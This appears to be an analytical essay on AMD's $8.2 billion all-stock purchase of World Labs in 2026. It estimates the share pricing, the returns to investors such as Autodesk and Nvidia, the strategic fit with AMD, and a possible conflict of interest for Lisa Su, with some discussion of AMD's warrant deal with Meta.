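The Meta warrant, issued on 23 February 2026, covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Meta committed to buy the first gigawatt of chips. It receives the right to the first group of shares once AMD has shipped that gigawatt, and the right to all 160 million only if it buys 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, up to $600 for the last group, and Meta must meet technical and commercial conditions.

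If everything vested and the shares were worth $600 each, Meta could buy $96 billion of AMD stock for $1.6 million, or $16 billion of stock for each of the 6 gigawatts. This works like a very large discount, which comes from diluting AMD's other shareholders. They would give up that much value only if AMD's share price had reached $600, in which case most of them would probably be happy with the deal.

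In its press release, AMD (2026) said the warrant gave the two companies a shared interest in carrying out the plan, and that AMD expected substantial revenue growth over several years. AMD had issued a similar warrant to OpenAI in October 2025, when they agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), OpenAI expected its first systems to start running in the last quarter of 2026, and Meta was still testing its own in July.

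A warrant gives the customer no cash upfront. Meta has to pay for the first gigawatt before it gets any shares, so the deal cannot rescue a customer that has run out of money. US accounting rules also generally require a company that gives shares to a customer to subtract their value, measured when it grants them, from the revenue on the sale. A chipmaker that buys shares in a customer at a fair price doesn't have to do this. Warrants can still encourage a customer to order more chips than it otherwise would, so the worry about inflated demand remains.

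### How far World Labs fits the pattern

Nvidia and AMD invested in World Labs, which used both companies' chips, so some of their money probably went back to them, some of it indirectly. When World Labs rented an Nvidia GPU from Google, it paid Google, which had already bought the chip and whose price also had to cover electricity and buildings and leave a profit.

No public document commits World Labs to buying anything from Nvidia or AMD, and neither company is known to have given it warrants. The closest thing to a purchase commitment is AMD's statement in March that World Labs would expand its computing on Instinct GPUs, but AMD gave no amount. By contrast, Thinking Machines and Anthropic made deals that paired an investment with a stated quantity of chips.

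The lack of a public commitment is only weak evidence that no private one exists. World Labs did not have to publish its contracts, and an agreement worth, say, $100 million would be too small for Nvidia or AMD to have to announce.

World Labs' spending could have had only a tiny effect on the chipmakers' revenue. If it had spent the entire $1 billion on Nvidia chips over two years, the $500 million a year would have been well under 1% of Nvidia's sales, which run to tens of billions of dollars every quarter. The same spending would have added about 1.4% to AMD's 2025 revenue of about $35 billion. World Labs also had to pay salaries and other bills, and it was splitting its computing between at least two makers' chips.

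Chip sales could have had a larger effect on the price of World Labs' shares. In the example above, the chipmaker earns $40 million on chips. If that sale depended on its investment, it can pay $100 million for shares worth $60 million and still break even. A financial investor paying the same price would lose $40 million. Investors that also sell to a start-up can therefore push its valuation above what its prospects justify.

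The prospect of selling chips to World Labs can't fully explain the February price, because Fidelity and Emerson Collective had no chips to sell and presumably paid about the same per share as Nvidia and AMD. They could still have overpaid, perhaps partly because two leading chipmakers were willing to invest, but they had to believe that the shares were worth buying purely as an investment.

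## AMD's purchase of World Labs and what the backers received

AMD, one of World Labs' investors, bought the company about nine months after the February round. In between, World Labs bought a robotics start-up and released a new model.

### SceniX and Atlas

In July 2026 World Labs bought SceniX, a robot simulation start-up. Marble could already generate a room for a virtual robot, but nothing in the room moved, and someone had to add every object the robot would handle. A robot simulator needs objects that respond realistically when the robot pushes or grips them. In a conversation dated 28 July and listed on World Labs' website, Casado asked Fei-Fei Li and Yunzhu Li about the purchase and about how training robots differs from training language models. One difference is that robot makers have no existing stock of data comparable to written text, so they have to record robots at work, which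 is slow, or simulate them.

The Atlas model followed in September. Deutscher (2026), in *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*, reports that Atlas can make a virtual copy of a factory or warehouse from a few photographs and simulate moving objects such as conveyor belts. In World Labs' earlier warehouse demonstration, someone had to add the conveyor belt by hand, so Atlas could save a lot of work. It also outputs depth data, which helps other AI models work out where objects are. Outside robotics, it can generate images and video from text and add visual effects to existing footage.

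Deutscher cites no independent test of Atlas, so this is probably World Labs' own account of what the model can do. The account also leaves out whether the model gets physical forces right, which matters most for robotics. A simulated conveyor belt can look right but push a box with the wrong force, and a robot trained on it would learn the wrong movement.

### The terms of the deal

AMD and World Labs signed their agreement on Saturday 26 September, according to AMD's filings with the SEC, and announced it the following Monday. AMD agreed to pay about $8.2 billion, all in its own shares. The companies expected to close the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved, and did so on 13 November. AMD announced the completion on Monday 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). AMD issued 14,978,322 shares, according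 to the filings.

This was AMD's second-largest acquisition, according to Lilly (2026), in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*. The largest was Xilinx, a maker of customisable chips, which AMD bought for about $50 billion in 2022. AMD's market value had passed $1 trillion the week before the World Labs announcement, according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *With AMD’s $8.2 billion World Labs deal, Lisa Su and Fei-Fei Li*, so the price was only about 0.8% of what AMD was worth.

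Paying in shares let AMD keep its cash but diluted its existing shareholders. AMD had roughly 1.6 billion shares before the deal, and the new ones reduced each existing stake by about 0.9%, so a 1% holding became about 0.99%.

### Turning dollars into shares

A buyer that pays in shares has to decide what each share is worth. AMD's price changes every second, and using the price at one moment would make the result depend partly on luck. The agreement used a ten-day volume-weighted average price, which gives more weight to prices at which more shares changed hands:

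average price = total dollars traded ÷ total shares traded

Here is an example with three days instead of ten.

| Day | Price | Shares traded | Dollars traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $540 | 10 million | $5.4 billion |
| 2 | $560 | 30 million | $16.8 billion |
| 3 | $520 | 10 million | $5.2 billion |
| Total | | 50 million | $27.4 billion |

The volume-weighted average is $27.4 billion ÷ 50 million = $548. The simple average of the three prices is lower, at $540, because it gives the busy second day no extra weight. At $548, the owner of a 1% stake in World Labs, worth $82 million, would get about 149,600 AMD shares.

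The choice of days determines who bears the risk of a fall in AMD's price. If the ten days come before the signing, the number of shares is fixed, and a fall to $500 by closing would leave the 149,600 shares worth $74.8 million. If the ten days come just before closing, the dollar value is fixed, so at $500 the same holder would get 164,000 shares worth $82 million, and AMD's other shareholders would be diluted slightly more.

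### Does the share count match $8.2 billion?

Dividing $8.2 billion by 14,978,322 shares gives about $547 a share, which is lower than AMD's share price when it announced the deal. That price was a little over $600, based on a market value of $1 trillion and roughly 1.6 billion shares. At $610 a share, AMD would have needed 13.4 million shares to pay $8.2 billion.

The number of shares issued looks too high, although there are two reasons to expect it to be too low. AMD already owned part of World Labs, and a buyer normally cancels the shares it holds and pays only the other owners. World Labs' staff also probably held options or shares that they had not yet fully earned. Buyers usually replace these with awards of their own stock, which turn into shares over the following years and so would not be among the shares issued at closing.

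If the $8.2 billion included AMD's own stake or the staff awards, AMD must have valued its shares at even less than $547.

| Part of the $8.2 billion not paid in shares at closing | Value of the shares issued | Implied price per AMD share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.2 billion | $547 |
| 5% | $7.79 billion | $520 |
| 10% | $7.38 billion | $493 |

The most likely explanation is that the ten days fell when AMD's shares were cheaper than at the announcement. That could have been in mid-September, before the company reached $1 trillion, or in November, before the closing. The share count alone isn't enough to determine how much AMD left out, because a lower share price and a larger exclusion have the same effect on it.

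AMD's accounts should eventually show what the backers received. Under US accounting rules, a company that buys the rest of a business it partly owns must revalue its existing stake and report the gain or loss. For a large acquisition, the notes to its accounts normally also list the shares it issued separately from the staff awards it replaced.

### What AMD wanted

AMD mainly argued that it would design better chips if it knew what future AI models would need. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that building computing platforms requires "a deep understanding of how models are evolving". *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD also said reasoning, robotics and simulation were putting new demands on computing, and that World Labs' expertise would help shape its plans for future products. *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026) likewise describes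 hardware, software and systems built around the needs of new models.

The argument makes sense because a chip takes several years to go from early design to sale. Suppose AMD is designing a chip for 2029 and has to decide how much memory to put next to the processor. If its researchers already know that world models will need to keep an hour of earlier frames available, AMD can add memory while the design is still open. If it learns this from a customer in 2028, it will have to wait for the next generation of chips.

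Before the purchase, AMD could already get some of this information from World Labs, which it had worked with on model training since 2025, and from large customers such as OpenAI and Meta. But customers have reasons to keep their best ideas secret, particularly from a supplier that also sells to their competitors. AMD's own researchers can show its engineers everything, including failed experiments, and can try out a chip long before it is ready to sell.

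AMD also had a more direct business reason to buy World Labs, whose models could help robot makers train their machines on AMD's data-centre chips and then run them on its smaller ones. Deutscher points out that robots often use the kind of chip that Xilinx made, and that AMD had recently introduced the Ryzen AI Embedded X100 series for robots. Nvidia already offered chips for both training and running robots, along with its Isaac Sim simulator.

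### Why World Labs sold

Li became an executive vice president and AMD's chief scientist, reporting to Su. She will not run a separate company or product line at AMD. World Labs said Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall would continue to lead its team with her. Its announcement mentions no role for the fourth founder, Christoph Lassner.

Li wrote in a post quoted by Oreskovic that without a focused hardware effort, AI is "hobbled in efficiency" and in scale and, for World Labs' purposes, "remains trapped in the digital world". World Labs said it needed to expand its efforts, reach more people and get closer to the hardware.

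Li's argument doesn't fully explain selling the company, because a start-up can rent chips. Joining AMD has two further advantages: she can now influence how it designs its chips, and her team's chips cost less. In the earlier example of circular financing, a customer paid $60 million for chips that cost $20 million to make. If a research team inside the chipmaker uses those chips, its employer pays only the $20 million, although it also loses a sale if it could have sold them to someone else.

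World Labs probably also sold partly because it would have needed more money. It had raised $1 billion, but its competitors Google and Nvidia could spend far more, and revenue from Marble was unlikely to cover much of its research costs. It would have had to raise money again, probably at a higher valuation than in February, and persuade investors that large sales were coming. AMD can afford to fund the work even if Marble never makes a profit.

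The sale may also change how people get World Labs' models. World Labs had charged for Marble, but it promised "widely accessible open models" when it announced the sale. AMD could offer the models for free and earn money from the chips that users need, as Nvidia does with its Cosmos model. AMD would lose almost no revenue by making Marble free, since even the generous estimate of $3.4 million a year from Marble subscriptions was about 0.01% of AMD's 2025 revenue.

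### Doubts about the price and the fit

*AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026) says in its summary that the purchase would narrow Nvidia's lead "a little". Oreskovic reported that AMD's shares were roughly flat in after-hours trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence of what investors thought of the deal, because the purchase price was under 1% of AMD's market value. Even if they had thought World Labs was worth only half of what AMD was paying, AMD's shares should have fallen by just 0.4%, which is too little to distinguish from normal after-hours price changes.

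As the price of a business, $8.2 billion is very hard to justify, because it is about 2,400 times World Labs' estimated annual subscription revenue of $3.4 million. AMD also got whatever remained of the money raised in February. If World Labs still had $600 million in the bank, for instance, the net cost was $7.6 billion.

AMD was mostly paying for researchers and their work. The companies did not say how many employees World Labs had, but if there were 200, AMD paid $41 million for each. The price could be worthwhile if they improve AMD's main products. AMD's revenue in 2025 was about $35 billion. If World Labs' advice raised sales by 2%, it would add $700 million a year. At a 25% profit margin, AMD would earn $175 million a year from those sales and need about 47 years to recover the price. For AMD to recover it in ten years at the same margin, World Labs would have to add about $3.3 billion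 to annual sales. That would be a large increase, but not an absurd one for a company of AMD's size that is growing quickly in AI.

How well World Labs fits AMD is less certain, because most AI chips run language models, which may need different hardware from world models. A chip with features for drawing 3D scenes could be worse for a chatbot company if those features take space from something more useful. Li's team could also study language models, but AMD would then be paying for less distinctive skills.

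AMD also became a competitor of companies it wants as customers. Atlas generates video from text, as do the models of Luma, which was running much of its work on AMD chips. AMD had also invested in Runway. These companies may now be more careful about telling AMD what they are building. The risk is probably manageable, since Nvidia develops its own world models and still sells chips to other companies that make them. But AMD could lose customers more easily than Nvidia could, because most of AMD's customers can already buy from Nvidia.

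AMD can't stop researchers from leaving. Staff awards that pay out over several years make it expensive to leave early, but a researcher who wants to start another world-model company could probably raise a lot of money.

### The return on the February round

World Labs has not published what each investor received, so the following figures are estimates. They depend mainly on the reported $5 billion valuation in February. Deutscher also gives that figure for the round, but does not specify whether it includes the $1 billion of new money. The simplest estimate divides the sale price by the post-money valuation:

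$8.2 billion ÷ $5 billion = 1.64

If the valuation was $5 billion before the new money, the post-money valuation was $6 billion and the result is 1.37. The next table applies this calculation to Autodesk, the only backer in the round whose investment is known. The last column assumes that World Labs issued 5% more shares between February and the sale, perhaps to new staff or to the owners of SceniX.

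| Post-money valuation in February | Multiple | Autodesk's $200 million becomes | With 5% more World Labs shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1.64 | $328 million | $312 million |
| $5.5 billion | 1.49 | $298 million | $284 million |
| $6 billion | 1.37 | $273 million | $260 million |

Autodesk therefore probably made between $60 million and $130 million on paper in about nine months. That figure could change a little, because buyers of private companies often hold back part of the price for a year or so in case of unexpected claims, and sellers usually pay their own bankers and lawyers. Autodesk's right to be paid first probably made no difference, because converting to common shares was clearly worth more than getting its $200 million back.

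The investors received AMD shares, so their profit depends on AMD's share price when they sell. If World Labs was valued at $5 billion in February, Autodesk would break even after a 39% fall from the share price used in the deal. If the valuation was $6 billion, it would break even after a 27% fall. If AMD did not register the shares with the SEC, the investors would generally have to wait six months before selling them on the market.

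A gain of 37% to 64% in nine months is excellent for a stock market investment, but much less than a venture investor hopes for when backing a company with hardly any revenue. The sale also removed most of the chance of a much larger gain, such as World Labs becoming worth $100 billion, because the backers now held shares in AMD, a large chipmaker, instead of World Labs. If World Labs' work tripled in value inside AMD, from $8.2 billion to $24.6 billion, it would add only about 1.6% to a company worth $1 trillion.

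That exchange was probably fine for Fidelity, which already owned AMD shares. The outcome was more mixed for Autodesk, which had invested partly to work closely with World Labs. Autodesk made a profit, but its research partner now belongs to a company with different priorities. Neither World Labs' announcement nor Deutscher's report mentions the Autodesk partnership.

### The return for the 2024 investors

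The people who invested in 2024 did far better. Contrary Research put World Labs' valuation at $200 million in April 2024, and $8.2 billion is 41 times that. An investor's shares gained less than 41 times, because World Labs sold new shares in each later round.

To see the effect, suppose the first investors paid $40 million for 20% of the company. Investors that summer then paid $100 million for 10%, and the February investors paid $1 billion for 20%. The first investors kept 90% of their stake after the summer round and 80% of what was left after the February round:

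20% × 0.9 × 0.8 = 14.4%

| Holder | Invested | Stake at the sale | Share of $8.2 billion | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | none | 57.6% | $4.72 billion | none |
| Spring 2024 investors | $40 million | 14.4% | $1.18 billion | 29.5 |
| Summer 2024 investors | $100 million | 8% | $656 million | 6.6 |
| February 2026 investors | $1 billion | 20% | $1.64 billion | 1.64 |

This rough model leaves out $90 million of the $230 million that World Labs raised in 2024, Cisco's investment, and any shares created for new staff. Including them would lower the earlier holders' returns. The multiple for the first investors is especially uncertain because it relies on Contrary's $200 million valuation. If the true figure was $400 million, they made about 15 times their money. The summer multiple is more likely to be too high than too low, since reports said only that the valuation was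 above $1 billion.

Even so, the spring investors clearly did better than the February investors. In this model, the spring investors made $1.14 billion on $40 million, while the February investors made $640 million despite putting in most of the money that World Labs ever raised. The venture firms that invested in both 2024 rounds, possibly including Andreessen Horowitz and Radical, probably made the best returns of any outside investors.

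### When the real figures should appear

The deal closed on 13 November. That date falls in the Autodesk and Nvidia quarters that run from late October to late January, and in the last quarter of AMD's financial year, which ends in late December. All three companies will report on those quarters in early 2027. Accounts for an earlier quarter could mention the sale only as an event after the quarter ended.

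Autodesk's report is the most likely to show what a backer received, because Autodesk made one very large start-up investment and the gain may be big enough to mention separately. Nvidia has so many investments that it could easily combine its World Labs gain with gains from others. AMD will probably give the most detail about the purchase as a whole, but it has no reason to list what each former shareholder received.

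### Nvidia's stake in World Labs

Deutscher writes that Nvidia was "poised to realize a significant return" from the sale, but does not report what it received.

If Nvidia still owned its World Labs shares at the closing, it most likely received shares in AMD, its main rival. The deal was all-stock, and a buyer normally pays all holders of the same class of shares in the same way. Nvidia could have sold its stake to another investor before the closing, or AMD could have agreed to pay it in cash. Neither World Labs' announcement nor the reports by Deutscher and Oreskovic mention either arrangement.

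Nvidia probably could not have stopped the sale either. Start-up investors commonly sign a "drag-along" agreement, which requires small shareholders to accept a sale once the board and a large enough group of owners have approved it. Without one, an investor with 2% of a company could hold up a sale that everyone else wanted. Strategic investors sometimes negotiate a right to early notice of a takeover offer so that they can make their own bid, but Nvidia is not publicly known to have had this right.

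Nvidia's stake in AMD would be tiny. Each 1% of World Labs was worth about $82 million, or roughly 150,000 of the shares AMD issued. If Nvidia owned 3%, it received about 450,000 shares, worth $246 million. That would be less than 0.03% of AMD, far too little to influence the company or give Nvidia access to information the public lacks. The money would also matter little to a company of Nvidia's size.

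Nvidia's 13F filing for the end of December, due in mid-February 2027, may show whether it kept the shares. Large investors must file this form with the SEC after each quarter to report their holdings of US-listed stocks. If the filing lists AMD, Nvidia kept at least some of the shares, but if AMD is missing, Nvidia may have sold them by then or never received any.

Losing a partner could matter more to Nvidia than the profit. Its tutorial on using Marble with Isaac Sim encouraged robot developers to stay on Nvidia chips. AMD now owns Marble and has a strong incentive to make it work just as well on its own chips. Cutting off Nvidia's users would be unwise, though, because there are many of them and they could switch to Nvidia's Lyra.

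### Was Lisa Su an early investor?

In her post about the sale, Li called Su a great friend and an early investor in World Labs. This could mean that Su invested her own money, or that AMD invested while she was running it.

The second meaning is more likely. AMD's venture arm had backed World Labs since 2024, and AMD later described the investment as the company's. In the February round, Latham & Watkins represented AMD itself. The 2024 reports named many individual backers, but not Su. People often credit chief executives with investments their companies made. However, the lists of individual backers were incomplete, and Li's wording fits a personal investment just as well.

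The difference matters because Su would have had a conflict of interest if she owned shares herself. She would have gained from a higher price for World Labs, when as AMD's chief executive she should want to pay as little as possible. Companies usually deal with such conflicts by having the executive tell the board about the stake and leave the decision to directors with no interest in the deal.

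US rules would also require AMD to tell its shareholders, because a listed company generally has to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which one of its executives has a material personal interest. On the rough estimate above, even $20,000 invested in the summer of 2024 would have grown to about $131,000, which is above that limit. The disclosure normally appears in the proxy statement, which a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. AMD usually publishes its proxy statement in the spring.

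AMD's own stake created a much weaker conflict, because AMD still had good reason to bargain for a low price. If it owned 3% of World Labs, each extra $100 million on the price would raise the value of its stake by $3 million but require it to pay the other owners $97 million more in shares.
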